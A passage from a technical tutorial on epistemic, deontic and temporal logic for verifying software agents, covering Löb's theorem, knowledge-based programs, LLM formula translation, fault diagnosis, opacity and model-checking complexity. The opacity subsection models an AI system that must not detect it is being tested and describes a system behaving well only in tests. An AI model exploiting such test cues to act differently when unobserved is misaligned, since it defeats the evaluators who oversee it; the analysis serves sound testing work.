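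But O(n/d) and d no longer imply a plain O n, because the best worlds overall contain no notice. We need a further rule to derive what the agent should do now, one that determines when a fact is settled enough to ignore the worlds where it is false. A dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones has such rules. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) applies it to a case with one reason for giving a treatment and one against. The system's language model expressed the precedence of one reason as a conditional duty, O(A1/F2), and the logic then yielded an unconditional duty to give the treatment.

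### Agents that know too much

A satisfiability test will not detect logical omniscience, which follows from the definition of K, as described in the first section. Suppose that the backup service encrypts its reports and the file agent has no key. If every world compatible with the encrypted text contains a backup, K_agent backup is true, and the agent may delete the file even though it cannot read the report. The same idealization affects reasoning about other agents. In van Ditmarsch and colleagues' example of a dinner arranged by e-mail, Bob works out that Ann cannot know he has read her message. They note that this assumes perfect reasoning by all agents.

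Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed awareness logic in the 1980s as a remedy. At each world, the model lists the formulas that each agent is aware of. Explicit knowledge, written X_a φ, requires that K_a φ is true and that φ is on a's list. If "backup" is not on the list of the agent with the unreadable report, delete → X_agent backup correctly fails. An agent can explicitly know "ok" and "if ok, then backup" without explicitly knowing "backup", so the distribution axiom no longer holds for explicit knowledge.

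However, someone has to write the list, and the logic doesn't constrain it, so an agent could be aware of backup ∧ ok but not of ok ∧ backup. Conditions that rule out such cases bring back some omniscience, and a list that contains every consequence of its members brings back all of it. Replacing a formula inside X with a logically equivalent one can also change the truth value, so a tool that simplifies the requirement before checking it may change the verdict.

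Awareness also weakens secrecy requirements, because G ¬X_a P secret passes whenever the modeller has left P secret off the intruder's list. It is therefore safer to use X for what an agent must know before it acts and K for what an intruder must never find out. A later section covers whether a real system computes what is on its list.

### Necessity and proof about one's own sentences

So far, "must" and "knows" have been operators, which combine with a formula to make a longer one. A system that stores its rules as text might instead treat necessity as a predicate that applies to the *name* of a sentence, as in Necessary("every deletion has a backup"). This allows general rules such as "every sentence in the safety manual is necessary".

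Richard Montague showed in 1963 that such a predicate cannot obey the usual laws. Take a theory that contains enough arithmetic to encode its own sentences as numbers, and write N⌜φ⌝ for "the sentence φ is necessary". Assume axiom T, so that N⌜φ⌝ → φ for every sentence φ. Assume also necessitation, meaning that if the theory proves φ, it proves N⌜φ⌝. Arithmetic allows us to construct a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "S is not necessary". Then:

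1. S ↔ ¬N⌜S⌝ (by construction)
2. N⌜S⌝ → S (axiom T)
3. N⌜S⌝ → ¬N⌜S⌝ (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬N⌜S⌝ (from 3)
5. S (from 1 and 4)
6. N⌜S⌝ (from 5, by necessitation)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so the theory is inconsistent. The same argument applies to a knowledge predicate that obeys these two laws.

Provability in such a theory obeys necessitation, so a consistent theory cannot have axiom T for all sentences. Löb's theorem, which came up with the readings of "must", shows how little of T is left. Write □φ for "the theory proves φ", and suppose that for some φ the theory proves □φ → φ. Construct a sentence S equivalent to □S → φ:

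1. □S → □(□S → φ) (from the construction, by necessitation and distribution)
2. □S → (□□S → □φ) (from 1, by distribution)
3. □S → □□S (if something is provable, then it is provable that it is provable)
4. □S → □φ (from 2 and 3)
5. □S → φ (from 4 and the assumption)
6. S (from 5, by the construction)
7. □S (from 6, by necessitation)
8. φ (from 5 and 7)

By Löb's theorem, if a theory with enough arithmetic proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ", it also proves φ. This limits an AI system that acts only when it has proved an action safe and is considering a successor that uses the same theory. To approve the successor in advance, the system would try to prove "if my successor proves an action safe, the action is safe" for actions it has not examined. It can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle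 in 2013. A system can approve a successor that uses a suitably weaker theory, but each successor in a series chosen this way would have a weaker theory than the last.

Montague's result does not apply to an operator because the grammar does not allow the sentence S. □φ is always longer than φ, so no formula can contain itself, and formulas have no names that other formulas could use to refer to them. S5 has both axiom T and necessitation, and it is consistent because it has a model with a single world, where □φ is true exactly when φ is. It stays consistent even when arithmetic is added, provided that the language does not also contain a predicate such as "the agent knows the sentence with number x" that obeys the same laws.

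An engineer who uses an operator instead of a predicate can't generalize over sentences. With a predicate, "The agent knows everything it reports" would be ∀x(Reported(x) → Known(x)). With an operator, it needs a separate formula for each possible report, such as report_ok → K_agent ok. Writing these formulas is a minor inconvenience if the system has a fixed list of reports, but it is impossible if the agent can report anything expressible in English.

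### Programs that test knowledge

Operators do not remove every circularity. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern, Yoram Moses and Vardi study knowledge-based programs, in which an agent's action depends on a test of what it knows, such as K_agent backup. What the agent knows depends on which executions are possible, and these depend on what the program does. An ordinary program resolves this circularity, and so counts as an implementation, if the knowledge tests, evaluated over the executions it produces, select exactly the actions it took.

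In this example, an agent's local state is a single bit that starts at 0 and permanently becomes 1 once the agent acts. The agent can observe nothing else, so it does the same thing whenever the bit is 0. Only two ordinary programs need checking, one that acts and one that does nothing.

| Knowledge-based program | Ordinary program | Result of the test | Action selected | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
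| If you know you will never act, act; otherwise do nothing | Acts | false | do nothing | no |
| | Does nothing | true | act | no |
| If you know you will act, act; otherwise do nothing | Acts | true | act | yes |
| | Does nothing | false | do nothing | yes |

The instruction "If you know you will never act, act" has no implementation. If the agent acts, it does not know that it never will, so it should have done nothing. If it does nothing in every execution, it knows that it will never act, so it should have acted. The instruction "If you know you will act, act" has two implementations. An agent that acts in every execution knows that it will act, so it should act, and an agent that never acts does not know that it will, so it should do nothing. A satisfiability test on K_a ¬F act or K_a F act would not reveal either result, because neither condition is contradictory.

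In both examples, the test concerns the agent's future. Fagin and colleagues show that a program has exactly one implementation if its tests concern only the present and past and the agents share a clock. One can then work out, moment by moment, which states are possible, what the agents know in them and what they do next. "Delete the file if you know that there is a backup" meets these conditions if the agent has a clock. "Delete the file if you know that the overseer will approve" fails them because its test concerns the future. If the overseer approves every deletion after it happens and approves nothing else, an agent that deletes the file and an agent that never does both implement the instruction.

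Checking G(delete → K_agent backup) against a finished model avoids this problem because the model fixes the executions before anyone evaluates K. The problem appears when an engineer gives the formula to an agent as a rule to follow or uses it to generate the agent's behaviour.

### How accurately language models write formulas

Formalizing requirements by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal estimates that an experienced coder can encode four or five pages of law a day. Language models might be faster, but a fluent translation can be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct on one benchmark. The survey calls specification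 the bottleneck because a model checker given a wrong formula can find no violation in an unsafe plan.

Both percentages come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models translate English descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL. An algorithm checked whether each translation described the same task as a reference. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% could be parsed as PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the right one. The 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B after additional training on such translations.

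These numbers are weak evidence about modal requirements. PDDL describes objects, actions, a starting state and a goal, and the subset that Zuo and colleagues used has no operators for knowledge, obligation or time. A large share of the errors came from models adding object types that the task did not use. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) that 3,086 of the benchmark's English descriptions, half of those for one of its three domains, are inconsistent with their references. That is about a fifth of the test set, so GPT-4o would score below 45% even if it received full credit for all of them.

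Scores also depend on the prompt. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), adding examples to the prompt raised the share of correct translations on Planetarium from 26.7% to 41.7%.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test for modal requirements. It uses language models to translate English into a logic of strategic ability, where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ means that the group A can ensure that φ always holds, whatever the others do. GPT-5.4 translated 69.4% of 218 test sentences correctly without examples and 85.6% with them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached 84.4%.

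Some of the sentences require two formulas. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" could mean that each rover can do so alone or that the rovers can do so together, and a translation had to include both readings. The scores depend on another language model to judge whether a translation preserved the meaning. That judge agreed with human experts on 81.8% of the cases they reviewed. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it gave its own translations only 63.4%.

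Horner and colleagues translated parts of an Australian telecommunications code. In one early attempt, a model turned a permission to close a complaint with the customer's consent into an obligation to close it. This error did not recur with later prompts. Another translation listed the exceptions that allow a company to close a complaint but omitted the general duty not to close it.

The closest test on belief formulas is in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), which used 125 sentences about what a player in a game believes. Small language models produced formulas equivalent to the reference in 69% to 91% of cases when the target language had operators such as "believes". When they had to express belief through probabilities and thresholds, this fell to 36% to 68%. One faulty translation of "The player believes that box 3 is empty"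 added that box 3 *is* empty, which turned a belief into a true belief. These results favour having a model write B_agent backup and a program expand the operator afterwards.

In *ToM-LM* (2024), a language model wrote formulas about what people know or believe and passed them to a model checker. Up to 91% of the resulting answers were correct, compared with 58% when the model answered directly. This doesn't prove that the formulas were correct, because a wrong formula can also yield the right "true" or "false". *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), a benchmark for temporal formulas, includes example executions as well as reference formulas, so one can also test a translation by its behaviour on those executions. Tests with the benchmark revealed significant weaknesses in translation systems that had previously looked reliable.

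Engineers also should not rely on a language model's quick judgement in place of the tests at the start of this section. Andrieu and Sileo asked five recent models whether an inference holds under a stated condition on accessibility. Each pair of questions used the same formulas under different conditions, with opposite correct answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. A model can score 50% by using the condition and ignoring the formula. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65% and the other four between 2.5% and 25%. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4% to 88.1% when it could reason before answering, but still got about one pair in eight wrong.

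Asking a model to review its own formulas can make them worse. In Vaccarino and colleagues' experiments on logic, constraint and planning problems, rewrites prompted by these reviews broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct. The researchers replaced the reviews with fixed checks, including whether the premises are consistent and whether the number of declared objects matches the text. The language model still wrote the repairs, but the system kept one only if it reduced the errors that the checks found. With this method, only 1.3% of the correct specifications were broken. The researchers caution that passing the checks does not prove that a specification has the intended meaning.

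## Modelling what each agent observes and remembers

Once a formula means what its author intended, the engineer needs a model to check it against. For requirements about knowledge, the model must specify what each agent can observe and how much of it the agent remembers, which ordinary models leave out. Both choices can change the result of the check. The choice about memory also greatly affects how much computation the check requires, and in some cases no algorithm for the check exists.

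### Interpreted systems

The usual format is the interpreted system, which describes each agent separately and then combines the descriptions. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, give each agent the following parts:

- a set of local states, one of which is the initial state
- a set of actions
- a protocol, which lists the actions available in each local state
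- a transition function, which determines the agent's next local state from its current one and the actions that all the agents take at that moment

As in the first section, a global state combines the agents' local states, and an agent can't tell apart two global states in which its own is the same. The deletion example needs two agents:

| | File agent | Backup service |
|---|---|---|
| Local states | waiting, ok | no backup, backup |
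| Initial state | waiting | no backup |
| Protocol | in "waiting": wait; in "ok": wait or delete | in "no backup": idle or copy; in "backup": idle or report |
| Transitions | "waiting" becomes "ok" when the service reports | "no backup" becomes "backup" when the service copies |

Each agent has two local states, which gives four combinations, the worlds w1 to w4. The system starts in w3 (waiting, no backup), moves to w2 when the service copies the file, and moves to w1 when the service reports. Nothing in the table leads to w4 (ok, no backup). To make w4 reachable, the engineer has to add an action "lose" that the protocol allows in the state "backup" and that leads back to "no backup". Forgetting about stale reports, the modelling mistake from the first section, means leaving this action out of the protocol.

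Facts belong to local states in this format, so "delete" needs a state that records the file agent's last action. The agent observes its own deletions if that record is part of its local state, but not if the record is part of a third component for the environment, as in the variants used earlier.

Bollig uses a different format, with one automaton for the whole system and a list of the facts each agent can see. An engineer can convert a model with local states into this format by numbering the local states and letting the agent see the binary digits of the number. Ten visible facts are enough for 1,000 local states.

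### Three assumptions about memory

Under observational semantics, an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state, so it cannot distinguish two situations in which that local state is the same. Under clock semantics, the agent also knows how many steps have passed. Under synchronous perfect recall, it also remembers its observation at each step.

Suppose the backup service keeps every backup for at least two steps after its report arrives. The service may then lose the backup, but "ok" stays on the agent's display. A report arrived at step 9, and it is now step 10.

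| Assumption | Two moments look the same to the agent if | Does it know at step 10 that there is a backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | its current observation is the same | No, because an old "ok" looks like a new one |
| Clock | its current observation and the step number are the same | No, because the "ok" might have arrived at step 2 |
| Synchronous perfect recall | its observations at all steps so far are the same | Yes, because it remembers that the display was empty at step 8 |

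An agent that deletes only within two steps of the report's arrival therefore satisfies G(delete → K_agent backup) under perfect recall but violates it under the other two assumptions.

Each row of the table lets the agent distinguish at least as much as the row above it. If φ is a plain fact about the system, with no knowledge operators, an agent that knows φ under observational semantics also knows it under perfect recall. So when it is unclear how much a system remembers, a requirement that an agent must know φ before it acts is safest to check under observational semantics, and a requirement that an observer must never find out φ is safest to check under perfect recall. This rule does not extend to formulas such as K_a ¬K_a φ, because a better memory can make ¬K_a φ false.

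No program with a fixed amount of storage has perfect recall over endless executions. If the file agent stores only the arrival time of the latest report, the most accurate model includes that time in the agent's local state and uses observational semantics. Including the time increases the number of local states.

Perfect recall also has an asynchronous version, in which the agent remembers its observations but doesn't notice steps at which it observes nothing, so it may be unsure how much time has passed.

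### Four systems with an invisible fault

Bollig uses four small systems to show how observation and memory affect fault detection. Each system sends a signal p at every step as long as nothing goes wrong. At most one fault occurs. The observer can see the signals p and r but not the fault. The requirement is the diagnosis formula from the first section, G(fault → F K_a P fault).

| System | What the observer sees if there is a fault | Diagnosable? | Steps from fault to knowledge |
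|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | p up to and including the fault, p once more, then r forever | yes | 2 |
| S2 | p forever | no | – |
| S3 | p up to the fault, no signal during the fault, then p forever | yes | 0 |
| S4 | p up to and including the fault, p for any finite number of further steps, then r forever | yes | no upper limit |

S1 and S2 are the two cases from the first section, with and without a later signal. In S3, healthy executions show p at every step, so a single step without a signal reveals the fault at once. (One example in Bollig's notes states that none of the four systems allows immediate detection, but a later one correctly gives S3 a delay of zero.)

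In S3, the observer's later knowledge of the fault depends on its memory. Under synchronous perfect recall, it remembers the gap and knows about the fault forever after. In general, under perfect recall, K_a φ implies G K_a P φ, so an agent that knows something now will always know that it was once true. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* points out that a memoryless observer loses the knowledge when p returns. The formula G(fault → F K_a P fault) still holds for that observer, because F includes the present moment and the observer knew about the fault for one step. An engineer who uses observational or clock semantics should therefore write G(fault → F G K_a P fault), which requires the knowledge to last. Under asynchronous perfect recall, the observer doesn't notice the gap, so it never learns of a fault after the first step.

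S4 passes the check, but its guarantee is weak. After a fault, the signal r always arrives eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. For any number D, some execution violates the stricter requirement that the observer know about the fault within D steps. This is possible only because the automaton for S4 has an acceptance condition, a rule that excludes executions that stay in the waiting phase forever. Without such a rule, a finite system in which a fault can stay hidden for arbitrarily long must contain a loop where the fault stays hidden, and an execution could repeat that loop forever. So in a finite system without such a rule, eventual detection implies detection within some fixed D. A verdict that faults are "eventually" detected may therefore depend on an assumption that the system won't stall, and it is better to state a maximum delay in the requirement.

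Detecting faults and confirming their absence are equivalent for a single observer with perfect recall. Bollig proves that the observer always learns of a fault within D steps if and only if, while there has been no fault, it always knows that there was none up to D steps ago. Both properties fail if a faulty execution and a healthy one still look the same to the observer D steps after the fault.

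The equivalence fails with several observers. Suppose every fault is followed by a signal to one of two overseers, who keep separate logs and receive no other signals. One of them always learns of the fault one step later, but neither can ever confirm that no fault has occurred, because a signal might have gone to the other.

### Tracking the states compatible with the observations

An algorithm can compute what an observer with perfect recall knows by storing the set of states that the system might be in, given the observations so far, instead of the whole history. At each new observation, it replaces this set with all the states that the system can reach from a member of the set by a step that produces that observation. The observer knows φ if φ is true in every state of the current set.

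For S1, four states are enough: "healthy", "fault" (the fault is happening), "delay" (it happened one step ago) and "signal" (r has begun).

| Observations so far | Possible states | Does the observer know P fault? |
|---|---|---|
| none | healthy | no |
| p | healthy, fault | no |
| p, p | healthy, fault, delay | no |
| p, p, p | healthy, fault, delay | no |
| p, p, p, r | signal | yes |

Further p signals leave the set unchanged, since a fault more than one step ago would have produced r by now. The first r rules out everything except "signal". A system with n states has at most 2^n such sets, so the construction always ends.

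The calculation worked because each state's name shows whether there has been a fault. Many models don't have this property. Suppose an agent either reads a confidential file at the first step or does nothing, and is in the state "idle" from the second step on. The observer sees nothing in either case. The set of possible states is then just {idle}, but P read is true after one history and false after the other, so the set does not determine whether the observer knows P read.

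*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* solves this by translating the formula into a second automaton, which runs alongside the system and records what the formula depends on from the past. For P read, it only has to record whether a read has occurred. The observer then tracks pairs, here (idle, read) and (idle, not read). Because the second pair is possible, the observer doesn't know P read. A longer formula requires more records, such as whether there has been a repair since the last fault, and the number of possible combinations can double with each one.

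When φ is about the future, the algorithm needs a different addition. It must count a pair against K_a φ only if some permitted execution continuing from that pair makes φ false. In S4, for example, it must ignore continuations that never reach r.

### Opacity, and an AI system that must not know it is being tested

Opacity is the opposite of diagnosis. The requirement G ¬K_a P secret holds if, after every history that contains the secret event, the observer considers some history without it possible. It is one-sided: the observer may learn that the secret event has *not* occurred. Two-sided opacity forbids both kinds of knowledge:

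G ¬(K_a P secret ∨ K_a ¬P secret)

The requirement that an AI system never know it is being tested can be written in the same way, although the opacity literature discussed here does not give this example. The observer a is the AI system, its observations are the prompts, files and tool outputs it receives, and the secret is that the session is a test. G ¬K_a P test then requires every test history to have a deployment history with exactly the same observations. If a test shows the system a folder that exists only on the testers' machines, there is no such deployment history and the requirement fails. Under perfect recall, a system that sees the folder once knows for the rest of the session that it is being tested. The deployment histories must also be ones that can really occur, because a modeller who adds imaginary ones can make any test meet the requirement.

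Even if the requirement holds, the system may have strong reasons to believe that it is in a test. Suppose that 1,000 tests and one real customer session begin with the same invoice from "Example Ltd". The customer session is a matching deployment history, so the system does not know that it is being tested. But if it knows these numbers and has no other evidence, it should be 99.9% confident that it is. Knowledge requires the claim to be true in every matching history, so a single rare exception removes it. To rule out the belief as well, a requirement must either use B_a instead of K_a, with a plausibility ranking that someone has to justify, or limit the probability that the system can assign to being in a test.

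For testing, the other half of two-sided opacity may matter more. It requires every deployment history to have a matching test history, which excludes a system that misbehaves only when it knows it has been deployed. Such a system behaves well in every test, and one-sided opacity does not exclude it. The matching requirement is hard to meet because the testers would have to reproduce everything the system might see in deployment, for as long as it runs.

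### What perfect recall costs

All the results in this table assume perfect recall. An EXPSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The time needed to solve a nonelementary problem eventually exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^n)). If a problem is undecidable, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

| What to check | Cost |
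|---|---|
| Diagnosis within D steps | polynomial time |
| Opacity | PSPACE-complete |
| Future-time formulas without nesting of different agents' knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with past operators | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Formulas with unrestricted nesting | nonelementary |
| Opacity in dense time | undecidable |
| Strategic ability with imperfect information | undecidable |

Checking diagnosis takes little computation because two executions are enough to refute it: one with a fault, and one without a fault that looks the same until D steps after the fault. An algorithm can search for them by running two copies of the system side by side. To refute opacity, it must find an execution with the secret and show that every execution that looks the same also contains the secret, which requires tracking the set of states the system could be in. There may be exponentially many such sets,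 but the algorithm only needs to store one at a time, using one bit per state.

**Past operators.** The same method works for future-time formulas, because whether such a formula can become false depends only on the present state and what may follow. A set of system states is therefore enough. With past operators, the observer has to track pairs of a system state and a state of a second automaton, as in the example of the confidential file. For a formula of length n, the second automaton may need exponentially many states, so storing even one set of pairs can take memory exponential in n.

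In July 2026, *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* proved that no method can avoid this in general. The proof encodes the puzzle of filling a corridor 2^m cells wide with coloured tiles so that touching edges match, which requires exponential memory. An execution lists the tiles row by row, and two tags may mark any two cells. The observer can't see the tags, so a single K_a covers all the ways of placing them, and past operators check whether the marked cells lie one above the other and match. A short formula can thus compare tiles that are 2^m cells apart. The result holds even for one agent, one knowledge operator and no time limits. It is a worst case, however, and opacity stays in PSPACE despite its past operator because P secret needs only one extra bit.

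**Nested knowledge.** The computation needed grows much faster when one agent's knowledge concerns another's. To check K_overseer K_agent backup, the algorithm must track which pairs the overseer considers possible, where each pair combines a system state with the set of states the agent might consider possible. With three system states, the agent has up to 8 sets, so there are up to 24 pairs and up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) sets of pairs for the overseer. If a third party must know what the overseer knows, the limit becomes a number with about 15 million digits.

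Nesting an agent's knowledge operator inside itself does not cause this growth, because K_a φ has the same truth value in all histories that a cannot tell apart. The simplest restriction is therefore to forbid K_b inside K_a, where a and b are different agents. Diagnosis by several observers can still be expressed, since "at least one of them knows" uses knowledge operators side by side.

Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2012), in *Model-checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, study a richer language, in which a formula can refer back to itself and so express common knowledge. They keep model checking decidable by allowing different agents' knowledge operators within a self-referring part of a formula only if one of the agents observes everything the other does. This excludes common knowledge between agents who each observe something the other does not. The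 complexity of model checking remains nonelementary.

**Dense time.** In a dense-time model, events happen at real-numbered times, and the observer sees the time of every visible event. Bollig shows that opacity then becomes undecidable, using the same construction that makes it PSPACE-hard when time is counted in steps. The construction turns any automaton A into a system with two kinds of execution. Private executions begin with the secret and continue with any sequence of signals, while public ones have no secret and continue only with sequences that A accepts. The system is opaque exactly when A accepts every sequence, since otherwise some private execution has no public counterpart. An algorithm can decide whether an ordinary automaton accepts every sequence by tracking sets of states, but Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved in 1994 that no algorithm can decide this for automata with clocks.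 The possible histories may differ in their clock readings, and there is no general limit on how many readings an observer would need to remember.

If time is counted in steps, an algorithm can again decide opacity. If the application needs dense time, one can still check whether diagnosis is possible within a time limit, because this only requires searching for two executions.

**Strategies.** Some requirements concern what agents can bring about. For example, ⟨⟨agent, service⟩⟩ G ¬loss means that the file agent and the backup service can together prevent data loss. With perfect recall, a strategy assigns an action to every sequence of observations that an agent might have made. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can decide such formulas in general. It constructs systems that simulate Turing machines,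 so an algorithm for the formulas would also decide whether an arbitrary program runs forever, which is impossible. The difficulty arises because agents must coordinate over ever longer histories while each sees only part of what happens.

Researchers have found several restrictions that bring an algorithm back:

- **No memory.** If each agent must choose its action from its current local state alone, there are finitely many strategies and a computer can try them all. An agent with 10 local states and 3 actions in each has 3^10, or 59,049. Arias and colleagues recommend this restriction for practical use. If the check finds no strategy, however, there may still be one that uses memory.
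- **Pooled observations.** Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, let a group act on its distributed knowledge. A virtual supervisor receives all the members' observations and tells each member what to do, but passes on no other information. This turns the group into a single player, which has nobody to coordinate with.
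- **Ordered observations.** Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, obtain an algorithm for systems with hierarchical observation, where one can rank the agents so that each sees everything that the agents below it see.

Dima and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of giving agents strategies based on complete information and putting a knowledge operator in front of the strategy operator. Suppose only one of two disks works, the agent can't tell which, and it has one attempt to copy a file. Whichever disk works, the strategy of using that disk succeeds. So K_agent ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F backup is true on this reading, although the agent doesn't know which disk to choose. To exclude such cases, the definition of ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ must require a single strategy that works in every situation the agent can't rule out.

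In the deletion example, the file agent sees only the report and the service sees only the backup, so neither sees everything the other sees. If a delivery receipt also showed the service whether its report had arrived, the service would observe everything the file agent observes, and the two would satisfy the condition of hierarchical observation.

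## Which standard methods apply to operators that are not invariant

Engineers developed most verification tools for requirements about facts and time. To reduce the amount of computation, these tools may rename states, merge states that behave alike, or look at each reachable state once without comparing it with others. Each shortcut relies on a different kind of invariance, and individual knowledge has only one of the three:

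| Kind of invariance | An operator has it if | K_a | Common knowledge | Distributed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | it makes no difference which world is which | no | no | no |
| Bisimulation | its formulas have the same truth value at matching worlds of two models | yes | yes | no |
| State by state | the truth of its formulas at a state depends on that state alone | no | no | no |

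### Swapping worlds

In a 1966 lecture, Alfred Tarski proposed that a notion is logical if it is invariant under every permutation of objects, meaning every way of swapping them around. "Everything" passes this test, but "horse" fails because swapping a horse with a statue changes what the word applies to. Later authors extended the test to modal operators by swapping worlds.

In the four-world deletion model, the agent cannot tell w1 from w4, where the report reads "ok", or w2 from w3, where there is no report. It knows at w1 and w4 that the report reads "ok". Swapping w1 and w3 turns the pair w1 and w4 into w3 and w4, the two worlds without a backup. If K_agent were invariant, the agent would therefore know at w3 and w4 that there is no backup. K_agent fails this test because the agent cannot tell w3 from w2 or w4 from w1, so it knows this at neither world.

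Necessity over all worlds is invariant, because permuting the worlds does not affect whether φ is true at all of them. The knowledge of an overseer who sees nothing is also invariant, since that overseer knows only what is true at all worlds. So is the knowledge of an agent that can tell all worlds apart, since that agent knows everything that is true. No other knowledge operator is invariant, because if an agent confuses one pair of worlds but not another, some permutation moves the first pair to the place of the second. *Invariance and Intensionality* (Grossi, 2018) gives the same two accessibility relations, the universal relation and identity, and adds the empty relation, under which no world is accessible.

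Philosophers disagree about whether operators that fail the invariance test are logical constants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* explains that the necessity operator of S5 passes the test, but that of S4, a logic with axioms T and 4 but not 5, fails. "It has always been the case that" also fails, because it depends on the order of time. One could weaken the test by considering only permutations that preserve accessibility and the order of time, but one would then have to explain why these relations must be preserved and others, such as the relation of part to whole, need not be. Grossi reports Novaes's objection that logicians widely use S4 operators, which seem no less formal than S5 operators.

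Even an S5 operator passes the invariance test only if its relation links all the worlds to one another or links each world only to itself. In the first case, the result depends on which worlds the model includes. Grossi argues for including all the logically possible ones. If the model contained only metaphysically possible worlds, and everything is necessarily physical, then "is physical" would count as a logical notion.

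An operator can also pass the invariance test by accident. The overseer's knowledge passes because this overseer happens to see nothing. Vann McGee's example is "unicorn negation", which means "not φ, and there are no unicorns". It works exactly like "not" only because there are no unicorns. Critics conclude that an operator's logical status also depends on how one defines it. Sagi (2015) rejects two of their arguments in *The Modal and Epistemic Arguments Against the Invariance Criterion for Logical Terms*. If a fact about the world helps to define an operator, changing that fact would change the operator's meaning, but it would not make the truths that the operator now expresses any less necessary.

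An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute. In *Logical Constants*, van Benthem (2002) finds a failed test useful because the counterexample usually points to "hidden variables", additional structure that a permutation must preserve. For K_agent this structure is the accessibility relation, so the requirement must specify it, for example by listing the variables the agent observes.

Symmetry reduction, which merges states that differ only in the roles of identical components, can give wrong results for knowledge operators. Suppose two identical servers can store the backup, and the agent can see only what is on server A. The agent knows that a backup exists if only A has one, but not if only B does, because it then cannot rule out that neither server has one. A model checker that merges these two states will give the wrong result about the agent's knowledge in one of them. It may merge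 them only if swapping the servers preserves every agent's accessibility relation as well as the facts and transitions.

### Turning knowledge into a quantifier

Once the accessibility relation is explicit, we can replace K_a with an ordinary quantifier over worlds. The standard translation does this for a whole formula. A basic fact p becomes p(x), "p is true at world x", and K_a φ becomes ∀y(R_a(x, y) → φ(y)), where R_a(x, y) means that y is accessible from x for agent a. This is just the truth clause for K_a in symbols. The requirement delete → K_agent backup becomes:

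delete(x) → ∀y(R_agent(x, y) → backup(y))

Each nested operator adds a quantifier. K_overseer K_agent backup, for example, becomes ∀y(R_overseer(x, y) → ∀z(R_agent(y, z) → backup(z))).

The result is a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some" applied to individual objects, which here are worlds. We can also write the S5 conditions on accessibility in this logic. For example, ∀x R_a(x, x) means that every world is accessible from itself. A modal formula is valid in S5 exactly if its translation follows from these conditions, so we can use ordinary first-order provers and solvers, which a later section describes.

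Distributed knowledge between agents a and b also has a translation, ∀y((R_a(x, y) ∧ R_b(x, y)) → φ(y)), because the group can rule out any world that either agent can rule out.

Common knowledge has no first-order translation. For any particular n, a formula can express that φ holds at every world within n steps, but no single formula covers all n. If one did, its negation would contradict the infinite list "φ holds within 1 step", "φ holds within 2 steps" and so on. But the negation is consistent with any finite part of the list, because φ might first fail further away. First-order logic is compact, meaning that a set of formulas is satisfiable if all its finite parts are, so the negation would also be consistent with the whole list, which is impossible. For a given finite model, one can avoid the problem by first computing which worlds are reachable in any number of steps and supplying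 the result as an extra relation.

### Merging worlds

Model checkers often replace a model with a smaller one that behaves the same way. The usual standard for "the same" is a bisimulation, which matches worlds in one model with worlds in the other under these conditions:

- Matched worlds agree on all the basic facts.
- If s matches s′, then every world accessible from s for an agent matches some world accessible from s′ for the same agent.
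- The same holds in the opposite direction, from s′ to s.

van Ditmarsch and colleagues state the preservation theorem: matched worlds satisfy the same formulas built from basic facts, "not", "and", individual knowledge and common knowledge. For individual knowledge, suppose that K_a φ is true at s, and take any world t′ that agent a considers possible at s′. Some world t that a considers possible at s matches t′. Since K_a φ is true at s, φ is true at t. If the theorem already holds for the shorter formula φ, then φ is also true at t′, and so K_a φ is true at s′. For common knowledge, we repeat the matching at each step of a path.

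The matching has to respect the accessibility relations, which a minimizer built for purely temporal requirements ignores. In the three-world model with an agent that never deletes anything, w1 and w2 both have a backup that remains in place whatever happens next. If "backup" is the only fact in the requirement, such a minimizer will merge the two worlds, although the agent knows about the backup only at w1.

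A correct bisimulation can save a lot of computation. *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) applies the idea to David Chaum's method for making anonymous announcements. In Chaum's example, cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without learning who. They sit in a circle, and each pair of neighbours secretly tosses a coin. Everyone then announces whether the two coins they can see landed the same way, except that the person who paid announces the opposite. The number of people who announce "different" is odd if and only if one of them paid.

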